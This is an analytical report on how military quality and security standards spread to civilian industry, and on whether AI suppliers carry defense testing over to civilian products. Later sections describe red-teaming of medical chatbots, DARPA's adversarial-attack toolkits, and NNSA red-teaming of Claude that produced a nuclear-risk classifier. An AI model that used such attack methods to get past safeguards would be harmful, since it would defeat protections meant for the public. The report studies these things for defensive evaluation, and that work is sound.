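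The specification applied only to companies whose contracts included it. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, says the specification was meant for complex military hardware, when the contract required controls on each step of the work, written instructions and advanced measurement.

The specification reached civilian industry through Europe, according to the National Academies' *Elements of ISO 9000*. NATO adopted its provisions in 1968, and Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted NATO's version in 1970. Large organizations outside the military were also starting to demand quality programs from their suppliers, but each had its own requirements, so a supplier might have to keep separate paperwork for each customer. In 1979 the British Standards Institution published BS 5750, the first commercial standard for quality management, which could replace these separate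 requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based its ISO 9000 series, first published in 1987, on these earlier standards.

By then, a company that made motors for washing machines might adopt the standard because its customers asked for it, without having dealt with a defense ministry. A defense standard had spread, but this took almost 30 years and depended on British officials and buyers at least as much as on the Pentagon. The National Academies' finding is also about where the text came from. Civilian buyers already had a problem with conflicting demands and might have written a common standard even if MIL-Q-9858 had never existed. The specification probably influenced what civilian quality management contains more than whether companies practice it.

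Civilian bodies also took over the military's sampling plans, which specify how many items an inspector should check and how many defects to tolerate. For a batch of 1,000 bolts, a plan might call for checking 80 and rejecting the batch if three or more are bad. The new owners changed some of the terms. ASTM's *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling* explains that "AQL" stood for "acceptable quality level" in the military originals and became "acceptance quality limit" in the civilian versions. This change is small, but a civilian body that owns a standard can also make larger changes to suit its members.

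The Pentagon eventually replaced its own quality standard with a civilian one derived from it. The Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3), Military Specification* (1995) withdrew the specification from new designs and set its cancellation for October 1996. Quality Digest's *International Standards* reported that the Pentagon now preferred its suppliers to use ISO 9001 or the closely related ISO 9002, although the amendment did not require them to be certified. Scrimshire's *Doing business with the MoD and NATO countries* reports that NATO's 2016 quality standard for suppliers incorporates the applicable requirements of ISO 9001.

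### The Orange Book

In 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but a few of its missions were secret. It wanted to process data for both kinds of mission on one mainframe that people without security clearances could also use. A Pentagon task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware had just concluded that no computer of the time could protect secret data under those conditions.

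*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Pentagon came to rate the security of commercial computer products. The Air Force first paid researchers to design a secure system. In 1972 a panel of advisers estimated that the lack of one cost $100 million a year, but their plan barely mentioned that computer makers also had other customers to satisfy. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the defense secretary's office, changed the strategy so that the Pentagon would publish criteria, companies would build commercial products to meet them, and government evaluators would rate the products.

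The Pentagon published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, soon known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, were D (minimal protection), C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. At C2, a computer had to control who could open which files, keep a log for auditors and keep data from deleted files out of new ones. At B1, it also had to label files and users by security level and stop programs from copying secret information to where a user with lower clearance could read it, even if the file's owner wanted to share it. Experts call this mandatory access control. A1 required formal verification, a mathematical demonstration that the design enforced the rules.

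No company had to submit a product for a rating. The Pentagon expected companies to get their existing systems rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build more secure products at B2 and above because customers would want them. In 1987 a government committee created some demand for C2 systems by requiring agencies that processed national security information to use them, under the slogan "C2 by '92."

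Evaluation was harder than the companies expected. An early draft named IBM's security software RACF as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 evaluators rated it C1. People at the time attributed the rating to RACF's failure to clear old data from reused storage. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the machine too much. A competing product cleared the data and received a C2 rating.

Other disputes were about what the text meant. The criteria required access controls on "named objects," and evaluators and companies argued over whether that included the channels programs use to pass messages to each other. The people who wrote the phrase shared years of research experience and presumably knew what they meant, but different people did the evaluations. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

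Evaluators also began to insist on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book asked for little documentation at those levels. The evaluators had the final say, so companies hired people to write documents that satisfied them but did not help the engineers.

By 1990, evaluators had completed 12 evaluations at C2. Three products had reached B1, and only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. "C2 by '92" did increase the number of evaluations, but two years late. Evaluators completed 17 in 1994, after never completing more than six in a year.

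Few customers wanted the highly rated systems. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, but stopped selling it and gave it to a security consulting company. Digital Equipment, another large computer maker, dropped its high-security product in 1990 because the market was too small. Civilian customers had no use for secrecy labels. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) said the emphasis on preventing disclosure "seems excessive to many commercial users of computers."

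The labels did not suit much military work either. The Naval Research Laboratory tried the model behind them on a military message system and found it almost unusable. Under a strict version of the rules, an officer reading a Secret message could not send even a one-word reply to an unclassified mailbox, because the software could not tell whether the reply gave away a secret. Designers exempted some trusted programs to get around this, which weakened the mathematical guarantee. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) adds that designers could not in practice eliminate covert channels, through which a program might, for example, leak a secret by making the computer alternately busy and idle. The ratings were also for standalone computers, as Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, and by the time companies had earned them, offices were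 connecting their computers to networks.

The United States evaluated only American products, so European governments set up a rival scheme, and companies that sold in both markets had to go through two evaluations. Around the end of the 1990s, governments replaced both schemes with the international Common Criteria. By 2015, 17 countries ran evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. For the first few years, the evaluations were much like the old ones, with long design documents and arguments over interpretation. Independent researchers then showed that rated products resisted attacks no better than unrated ones. In 2014, the American scheme stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost, and tested only specific features.

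Lipner concludes that the negatives of the Orange Book "appear to outweigh the positives," mainly because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. He reviewed the criteria before publication and later created Microsoft's program for developing secure software, so he knows the subject well but is not a neutral judge of government evaluation. *Musings on a Book of Orange* gives the criteria more credit and argues that they improved the security of some commercial products.

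The best evidence for that view comes from the C2 level. Most large companies submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, so a bank that bought one got the same access controls and logs as the Army. These features are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway.

### The 1994 Perry memo

While evaluators were still rating operating systems, Defense Secretary William Perry decided that the Pentagon should impose fewer standards of its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* reported his view that military specifications had cut the defense industry off from the rest of American business. As a result, he said, weapons cost more, arrived more slowly and contained older technology than products already on sale to civilians.

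The Pentagon had already been trying to reduce its dependence on military specifications for more than 20 years, "with only modest success," according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994).

In his June 29 memo, *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994), Perry told buyers to use performance specifications first and civilian standards second. While a detailed specification might list the parts for a vehicle radio and how to solder them, a performance specification would require only that the radio work at 40 degrees below zero and survive a fall from a truck. A company that already sells rugged radios to oil drillers could then bid with its existing product. Military specifications became a last resort that required a waiver. Ship reactors were an exception, as the director of naval nuclear propulsion kept the power to choose their standards.

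Perry also ordered the services to reduce direct government oversight. They were to replace some testing and inspection during development and production with civilian standards and companies' control of their own processes. This is the clearest earlier example of the military deliberately accepting commercial norms. Those who now buy AI as an ordinary commercial product are following a policy from the same decade.

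In a follow-up Department of Defense memorandum, Perry complained that single plants were running several management and manufacturing systems for the same purpose. He ordered changes that would cover a whole plant at once. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that the Pentagon had 4,400 contracts with the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas alone and planned to ask the company to switch all of them voluntarily instead of renegotiating each one. Officials later counted at least 140 facilities that had moved to ISO 9000, according to another Department of Defense memorandum. If plants ran duplicate systems even for different government customers, a military requirement could easily stay in one part of a factory without affecting civilian work elsewhere in it.

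The savings are hard to establish. Government Executive reported that the Pentagon expected companies' transition costs to cancel out the short-term savings in many cases, and that the Pentagon would not pay those costs. The military services later estimated how much purchasing reforms had saved on 63 major weapon programs. Those estimates covered many reforms besides Perry's, and the services had been told that savings would help pay for new weapons. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1997) examined whether the estimated savings would free money for other weapons, which is harder to show than a lower price for a particular part.

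The Navy had particular trouble revising its specifications, missing both its budget and its own deadline. *Reforming Mil-Specs*, a RAND study by Lowell, Drezner and Lorell (2001), tentatively blames the structure of the Navy's purchasing bureaucracy and real doubts about the reform itself.

There is less evidence about quality, and most of it is indirect. According to the National Academies, many people read Perry's memo as an order to rescind all military standards, although he had allowed them as a last resort. When the Pentagon dropped its quality specifications, large aerospace companies began sending suppliers their own supplementary requirements. *Aerospace Basic Quality System Standard* (1997) describes how the industry then wrote a single standard, based on ISO 9001, that included the requirements of the Pentagon, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Aerospace buyers evidently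 thought the general commercial standard was not strict enough for aircraft. They added what was missing, but they had a direct interest in reliable parts and employed engineers who knew what to ask for.

### Supplier cybersecurity

More recently, the Pentagon has tried to make suppliers protect its data. A machine shop that makes a bracket for a fighter jet may hold drawings that are sensitive but not classified. Its contract requires it to protect them by following SP 800-171, guidance from NIST, a civilian agency. The requirements include controlling who can open a file and planning how to respond to a security breach.

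For years, the Pentagon mostly took companies' word that they had complied with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors it had audited did not consistently use required protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. In 2020 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to make sure companies followed the rules, according to GAO's *DOD Should Address External Factors That Could Impede Program Implementation* (2026). Companies complained that the first version was too complex, and the Pentagon simplified it in 2024. It published the final contracting rule in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025).

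The first phase of CMMC relied on self-assessments. The second, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have required an assessment by an outside company for many contracts, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) said the program had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was driving innovative companies out of defense work. According to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, officials were to remove requirements for outside assessments from contracts and requests for bids. Companies must still protect the data and assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them.

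The cost of outside certification was a serious problem for small companies. The Small Business Administration estimated that a small firm could pay as much as about $593,800 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026), which is about 12 percent of a year's revenue for a machine shop with $5 million in annual sales. There were also too few assessors. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were around 100, when experts thought the program needed thousands.

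It is less certain that certification caused most of the expense. *CMMC Pause*, the security company Hive Systems' summary of Federal News Network reporting, says companies often complained to the Pentagon about software licenses, specialized systems and confusion over which information needed protection. A company that follows SP 800-171 has to pay for much of that even if nobody checks its compliance. Some firms that found certification too expensive may not have been paying for the security their contracts already required.

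Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that more than half of over 1,100 responses supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, because an assessment shows only how a company was doing on one day. She also objected that CMMC protected data but did not help a manufacturer keep its production line running during an attack. The outside assessors, who stood to lose business, reasonably asked how the Pentagon would now prove that companies were following the rules. Davies admitted that it had not yet solved this.

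Two industry surveys from August 2026 suggest that self-assessment is still unreliable. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that contractors' confidence had risen faster than their ability to prove compliance. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores, even though these were the highest ever. The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell security products and services to contractors, so they benefit if contractors are worried.

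Another survey suggests a more lasting effect. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most of the contractors who answered were still working toward certification or already had it, and that their security spending had hardly changed. The survey came from Redspin, which is in the certification business, and its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors. But some companies had already spent the money, and others may expect the requirement to return.

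Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes. According to Hive Systems, the options included a narrower restart of the second phase and credit for work done under other security frameworks, but the Pentagon had not approved any of them by the end of the month.

CMMC has probably had little effect on civilian products, even among companies that take it seriously. A machine shop can keep its Pentagon drawings on a separate network and leave the rest of its computers as they were. Even if the shop improved security on all its computers, that wouldn't make the parts it sells any safer.

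### When defense standards spread

The Pentagon's share of the market explains why its contractors complied with its standards, but it is a weaker explanation for why other companies did. A missile maker had few other buyers and could hardly refuse MIL-Q-9858, but the civilian companies that adopted BS 5750 had no obligation to the Pentagon. In computing, the government was too small a customer even to get the products it wanted. And a small parts maker with plenty of civilian work can give up its defense contracts rather than follow an expensive Pentagon rule.

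Usefulness to civilians mattered more. Every manufacturer needs to trace a bad batch to its source, but few civilian offices need software that stops a cleared employee from sharing a file with an uncleared colleague. The same was true of the Orange Book's individual requirements, since logs and access controls became normal in civilian use and secrecy labels did not.

Cost and speed depended partly on what the evaluators examined. A radio maker could release a new model under factory procedures that the government had already reviewed. Orange Book evaluators instead rated a particular version of a product, an approach that works less well the more often the product changes. Several companies repeated the process for a later version.

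Independent checking is necessary but expensive. The cybersecurity audits showed that a company's claims about itself could be very unreliable, but outside assessments cost enough to threaten the program that relied on them. Independent evaluators also do not help if they check the wrong things. The Orange Book's evaluators were strict and had no stake in the products, but attackers still got into the systems the evaluators had approved.

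A civilian standards body adopted the descendants of MIL-Q-9858, which brought them users the Pentagon could never have reached. Such adoption helps a useful standard spread, but it doesn't fix a poor one, and the Common Criteria became an international standard with a bad method inherited from earlier work.

For AI, this suggests that general practices, such as keeping records of training data and model versions, are more likely to spread than mission tests or government ratings of particular models. Such ratings would quickly become obsolete because companies release new models often. A defense test would be most likely to spread if it also solved a problem for civilian customers and NIST or ISO then adopted it. Drone makers are more like the radio maker than chatbot companies are, because their military and civilian customers share more needs.

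The comparison is weak on cost, because an expense that could drive a machine shop out of defense work would be trivial for a company with a $200 million award. It is also weak on timing, because quality management had decades to spread from one institution to the next, and nobody knows whether AI companies or their products will stay recognizable for that long. Three cases are also a small and probably biased sample, because historians write about standards that succeeded or failed on a large scale, and many others may have disappeared without any record of their effects.

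## Whether suppliers reuse defense testing in civilian products

A supplier that has built a test for the Pentagon can use it on its civilian releases too, putting every product through one process. Or it can keep a separate defense version with its own tests and leave the civilian product unchanged.

### One process or two

The company has to compare two costs and a benefit. The added cost is what it would pay to extend the defense tests to its civilian releases, in engineers' time, computing and delay. The civilian benefit is what the extra testing would earn or save in the civilian business, for example by winning over a cautious hospital. The separation cost is the expense of maintaining a distinct defense version, which needs its own updates, staff and records. One process is cheaper if:

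added cost − civilian benefit < separation cost

In a hypothetical example, extending defense tests to civilian products would cost a company $30 million a year and bring civilian benefits worth $5 million, for a net cost of $25 million. Maintaining a separate defense version instead would save the company $15 million a year if that version cost $10 million, but would cost $15 million more if the version cost $40 million. The tests and customers are the same in both cases, so the choice depends only on the cost of a separate version.

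Language-model companies can probably offer separate versions of their products cheaply, because they can give different customers the same trained model with different safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public, it also offered vetted people and organizations Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as the same model with more permissive safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. This suggests that a company can sell two versions without paying to train two models, although Anthropic did not divide these versions between military and civilian customers.

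A drone maker would usually have to pay more to make separate military and civilian versions, because a second airframe or flight controller needs its own parts, production line and flight tests. The civilian benefit is probably larger too, because military and civilian customers need many of the same things from a drone. Both differences favor a single process. The company could still separate some features. If it installed target-recognition software only on the Army's drones, it would have no reason to test that software for a power utility.

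The formula leaves out who paid to develop the test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test costs $20 million to develop and $4 million to run on a civilian product, where it brings $10 million in benefit. A company with no defense business would spend $24 million to gain $10 million, so it wouldn't develop the test. If the Pentagon has already paid for development, the company spends only $4 million for the same gain, so it runs the test on the civilian product even if separate versions would cost it nothing. This is carry-over, because the public would not have got the test without defense money. But if the civilian benefit were $30 million, the company would have developed the test anyway, and the Pentagon would deserve little credit. The best candidates for carry-over are therefore tests that civilian customers value, but not enough to pay for their development.

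Secrecy can override all of this, since a company can't run a classified test on a public model in an ordinary office.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines

In March 2020, the Defense Innovation Unit began an early attempt to apply the Pentagon's ethical principles inside companies. It published its guidelines in November 2021. VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) reports that the unit wrote them with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance* notes that they applied only to the unit's own contractors.

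The guidelines consist of worksheets for planning, developing and deploying an AI system. A company and its Pentagon customer write down where the data came from, how they will measure performance and who might be harmed. After deployment, they are supposed to keep checking whether the model's original assumptions still hold as conditions change.

In 2022, 11 companies tried the guidelines on prototypes, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. The guidelines were not legally binding by themselves, but a contract could require a company to follow them. Companies usually proved compliance with a completed worksheet that the unit had accepted.

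Each worksheet took roughly 2 to 6 hours, or 6 to 18 hours for all three stages, although riskier projects could take much longer. A company could easily spend that much time on a civilian release, so the added work can't have been much of an obstacle. But the worksheets provided only modest assurance, because the Defense Innovation Unit considered the process successful if people had raised and documented problems, whether or not they had solved them. A company could most easily carry over the habit of writing down risks.

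Several of the companies gave answers too short for the unit to assess. One hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercially sensitive information about its algorithm. The unit promised confidentiality and accepted a description of the company's metrics instead of its source code. Most companies that reached the deployment stage were slow to share how they ran and monitored their models unless the government specifically required it. However, a company may withhold a method from the government and still use it on all its products.

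Competing standards made it harder for companies to design a single process for defense and civilian products. ISO, NIST, IEEE and others had published standards for responsible AI, but the Pentagon had not told companies which ones matched its own guidance. A company that already followed NIST's framework for its civilian customers couldn't be sure how much of that work would count with the Pentagon.

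Quantifind, one of the participants, tested the guidelines on a project that helped military analysts find criminal networks and foreign influence in public data. In *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's “Ethical Principles for AI”*, the company writes that the guidelines mirrored many principles "already in practice at Quantifind." That account makes the company look good, so it may understate what the company learned. Quantifind does say the project showed why developers should weigh the better performance of larger language models against the biases they can introduce. It could apply that lesson to civilian work, but it doesn't describe any civilian product that changed.

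The unit also noticed that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall. They may have been better companies to begin with. Someone who looked only at the end of a project might credit the guidelines for habits the company already had.

Jared Dunnmon, then the Defense Innovation Unit's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that the guidelines drew on feedback from companies, many of which had already thought about the same issues. He hoped the guidelines would also be useful in the private sector. CDAO says it later built its toolkit partly on them. There is therefore good evidence that commercial practice reached the Defense Innovation Unit and then the wider Pentagon, but not that the guidelines have influenced civilian products.

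### Scale AI's tests for CDAO

In February 2024, CDAO hired Scale AI, a company that labels data and tests models, to work out how the Pentagon should evaluate large language models. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating* (2024) explains why this is harder than testing image recognition. Testers can check whether a photograph contains a vehicle, but a language model might write five summaries of a battle report that are all generally accurate and still differ in meaning.

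Scale planned to have people from the Pentagon help write questions and good answers, which several layers of reviewers would check. A good answer was one that a competent person in the military would give. Scale would hold these examples back for testing, run existing models on them and record the results in model cards. It also planned to automate much of the work so that CDAO could quickly get a basic picture of each new model. Eventually, a model would alert officials if it went outside the subjects Scale had tested it on.

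Scale AI was already testing language models before this contract. In its announcement, the company called itself the leading testing partner for frontier AI companies and said it would add defense benchmarks to its existing platform. The Pentagon was buying a civilian method and adapting it, as it did with model cards.

Scale could still reuse methods from its defense work for its civilian customers, who included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and General Motors. If military reviewers found a better way to settle disagreements over a summary, for example, Scale could use it on its next job for one of those companies. The test questions would be less useful, because few civilian products need military vocabulary and a hidden test loses its value once developers have seen the questions. Scale also had a conflict of interest, because it might have to judge models from companies that were paying it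 for other work.

CDAO has since bought much more from Scale. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CDAO raised the ceiling on a September 2025 agreement from $100 million to $500 million. The agreement covers labeled images and decision-support software as well as tools for testing generative AI, so the ceiling is a poor measure of spending on tests. Military teams can use Scale's platform to adapt and test models on classified networks. Scale AI's *From Prototype to Production* stresses that they can use their own classified information, which they could not give to a public tool.

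That feature makes the platform more useful to the military but its results harder to reuse in civilian work. Scale's public accounts of this work contain strong evidence that its civilian methods moved into defense, but no example of a civilian test that began with CDAO.

### Crowdsourced red-teaming

CDAO's trial of medical chatbots had more obvious civilian uses. CDAO and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had more than 200 volunteers from military medicine attack three popular language models, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). The volunteers, who included clinicians and health care analysts, had the models summarize clinical notes and answer requests for medical advice, using fictional patients to protect real ones.

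The testers reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some of them related to demographics. The Pentagon did not describe these in detail. A hypothetical example is a model that tells a man with chest pain to go to the emergency room but tells a woman with the same symptoms to rest. A fix would be as valuable to civilian hospitals as to military ones. We can't tell from the number of findings how serious they were or how many described the same fault.

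The trial could have improved the public models if CDAO had sent its findings to the companies and they had retrained their models. However, CDAO masked the models' names to prevent bias, and the Pentagon would not reveal them afterward, so outsiders can't compare the public versions from before and after the trial. The Pentagon also did not announce any requirement that the companies fix anything.

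CDAO planned to turn the trial's results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and into a playbook for other parts of the Pentagon. A benchmark might have more influence than the trial. If companies knew that the Pentagon would compare medical advice given to men and women, they could correct the underlying model before bidding, which would also benefit civilian patients. But CDAO would have to keep the exact questions hidden, or companies could train their models to answer them without removing the bias.

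The trial shows that the Pentagon can test commercial chatbots with the people who would use them. It doesn't establish that the three companies reused that testing in civilian products, because no public account describes what they did next.

### Test tools that anyone can use

Defense agencies can also pay for testing software and give it away to encourage a practice, instead of making that practice a condition of a sale.

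The best-documented example is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks on AI models and defenses against them. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four kinds of attack that the collection covers: data poisoning, evasion, extraction and inference. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes the input to fool the model, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. Extraction copies a model by asking it many questions, and inference uses a model's answers to uncover private facts about its training data.

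DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, helped fund the toolbox but did not start it. Muppidi (2018) described it in April 2018 as the work of IBM's laboratory in Dublin. DARPA was still recruiting researchers for GARD, its program on deceptive attacks, in early 2019, when it invited them to a meeting for potential applicants, according to DARPA (2019). DARPA program manager Bruce Draper said that GARD took IBM's existing library and "made it better," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

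In December 2021 the program released Armory, which uses the toolbox to run the same attacks repeatedly under controlled conditions, so that testers can compare defenses fairly. DARPA (2021) also described a set of images for testing how well object detectors withstand adversarial patches, which are physical patterns designed to fool them. Google contributed "test dummies," which are defenses with known flaws. Beginners can practice on them by working out why a defense that looks sound fails against a slightly different attack.

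Draper gave a reason to think companies would not have done all of this themselves. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, he said Silicon Valley had done less work on such defenses partly because most of its AI, such as film recommendation, was not critical to safety. He worried that once self-driving cars fill the roads, an enemy could paralyze a city by making them crash, without attacking any military target.

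His argument fits the case in which civilians value a test but won't pay to develop it. A carmaker could download Armory and pay only for the engineers to run it. But Draper also recalled that attackers learned to fool one company's AI malware detector and then went after the company's customers. The risk of losing customers this way gave security companies some reason, even then, to buy defenses without DARPA's prompting.

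There is therefore fairly strong evidence that DARPA affected the tools, but only weak evidence that it affected civilian products. Showing an effect on products would require an example of a supplier that used Armory on a civilian release, found a weakness and fixed it. *Armory-library*, a later version of the software, is a package for "the general ML user," but its availability doesn't show that anyone used it. GARD also started with image recognition, so its tools were more relevant to cars and drones than to chatbots.

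A CDAO presentation on its testing software lists 11 tools and marks five as existing open-source software, including IBM's toolbox and Armory. At the time, people needed an email address from the government or an affiliated research center to access CDAO's repository. This kept most commercial developers out, although they could get some of the tools elsewhere.

One of those tools is the Natural Robustness Toolkit from Kitware, a software company, which alters images to imitate realistic changes in a sensor or its surroundings. A tester could use it to estimate how well the vehicle finder would work with a different camera, and a warehouse could test a robot the same way. CDAO's list does not mark the toolkit as existing open-source software, but according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the company has since released it for anyone to use and modify. That makes it a more likely example of a defense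 tool being reused in civilian products than IBM's toolbox, which was public before the Pentagon got involved. However, Kitware doesn't name any civilian users, and its next contract, worth $2.2 million over one year, was meant to increase the toolkit's use within the Pentagon.

IBM also built a separate extension of its toolbox with CDAO. The extension is geared more toward military needs such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. IBM published the code for both the toolbox and the extension, so civilian developers can adopt military features they find useful. Because the code is public, having separate versions hinders reuse less than it would for a model on a classified network.

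Simulation tests could also be reused in either direction between military and civilian products. Engineers can simulate a car or armored vehicle losing its satellite signal a thousand times without wrecking anything. Applied Intuition has both carmakers and the military as customers, so it could offer one a test that it developed for the other. If the Army asked for simulated dust storms and the company later offered them to makers of mining trucks, that would be carry-over from defense. If carmakers paid for the test first, the military would be adopting a civilian method. Having both kinds of customer doesn't establish which route a particular test took.

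### The nuclear-risk classifier

The clearest case of government testing that changed a civilian AI product came from the Energy Department, outside the Pentagon's procurement system. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in April 2024. In a secure environment, NNSA staff tried to make Claude reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons.

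After a year, the two sides began to build a safeguard, which Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes in detail. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

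The NNSA had to protect nuclear secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could give the other its best test data. Anthropic instead generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

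In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful, a much larger share than on a public chatbot, and that a set of 300 prompts would contain only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 9 percent chance of wrongly flagging none of those 80. At that error rate, it would raise 3,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear power.

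Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experimental safeguard on a share of Claude traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it wrongly flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that it could identify these as harmless by using another tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

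So we know how this civilian product came to change. The change is strongly linked to the government, because a private company could not have assembled a list based on the NNSA's classified knowledge by itself. But Anthropic took part voluntarily, and no purchasing rule required it to build the classifier.

The red-teaming began 15 months before the Pentagon's July 2025 award to Anthropic, so the award did not start that work, although the classifier became public in August, a month after the award. The red-teaming also predated Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies by several months. That partnership began in November 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). These dates don't rule out the possibility that Anthropic cooperated with one agency in the hope of selling to another.

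The NNSA's list could be a useful precedent for the Pentagon. Military testers could tell a supplier, at a lower classification level, what kind of mistake its model had made while keeping the classified mission secret. For example, they could report that the model confuses the dates of two similar documents without revealing what the documents said. The supplier could then write its own examples and fix the public version.

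Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA if they chose to. A purchasing rule might reach more companies, but it would not give their engineers the nuclear knowledge that made this project work.

Voluntary cooperation can also end for reasons unrelated to its results. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that in March 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of that technology. The review put the partnership in doubt. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier it had already built, but without the NNSA it would have more trouble updating the list as new risks appeared.

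### Models that only the government can use

Anthropic also built a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for US national security agencies that work in classified environments. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models refuse less often when users give them classified material, are better at reading intelligence and defense documents, and are more proficient in languages that matter to national security.

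A public chatbot might reasonably refuse to summarize a document marked "Secret", since the user may have stolen it. On a classified network, the same refusal would annoy an analyst who is allowed to read the document. Military testers would therefore count the refusal as a failure, even though the company might want it from its public model. If Anthropic applied the military requirement to its public model, it could make that model less safe.

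Feedback from government customers changed the behavior of a government product, which is good evidence that it is separate from the commercial one. It doesn't show that every part is separate. Improvements in reading long documents or analyzing cybersecurity data could also help a bank, and Anthropic may have put some of them into both versions.

Anthropic says that the Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models, though its announcement gives no results. If so, the company extended its civilian tests to a defense product, which is the opposite of reusing defense tests in civilian products. It probably had good reason to, since running an existing test on one more model takes little work compared with designing a new one, and a company would be embarrassed if its government model failed a test that its public model had passed.

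OpenAI has described its military safeguards similarly. In a statement about its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them use*, it said it would "retain full discretion over our safety stack," meaning the layers of protection around its models. It also said it would deliver the models through the cloud and involve OpenAI staff with security clearances. On this account, the company brings its own safeguards to the military and decides when to change them.

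Those cleared employees could apply what they learn from defense testing to the civilian product. An employee who saw a military user get past a safeguard couldn't repeat a secret question to colleagues but might be allowed to describe the safeguard's weakness. Whether this happens depends on security rules and on what the employees are assigned to do.

The government versions suggest that companies can separate government and commercial products to varying degrees. A company may use the same underlying model, run the same safety tests on both versions and still make them behave differently. Under the cost formula, it can share whatever is expensive to duplicate and build separately whatever military customers want changed.

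### What a company's own documents can prove

Researchers could look for references to Pentagon testing rules in the safety frameworks of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and in the assurance documents of defense companies such as Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI. A reference would show that someone at the company knew about a rule, but not that the rule had changed a test.

Companies have commercial reasons to cite the Pentagon. Domino, which sells software for managing AI models, markets its product as a way to follow CDAO's testing framework. It links its features to methods the framework recommends, such as A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product. Software companies ran A/B tests long before CDAO existed, so the framework may have changed how Domino describes the feature to military customers without changing the feature itself.

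A defense company might likewise cite Directive 3000.09 because the officials who buy its weapons have to follow it. We could infer little from that about how the company tests software for a hospital. Even if the company cited the directive in a document about civilian products, it could be describing something it already did before the rule, just as Quantifind recognized its own habits in the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines.

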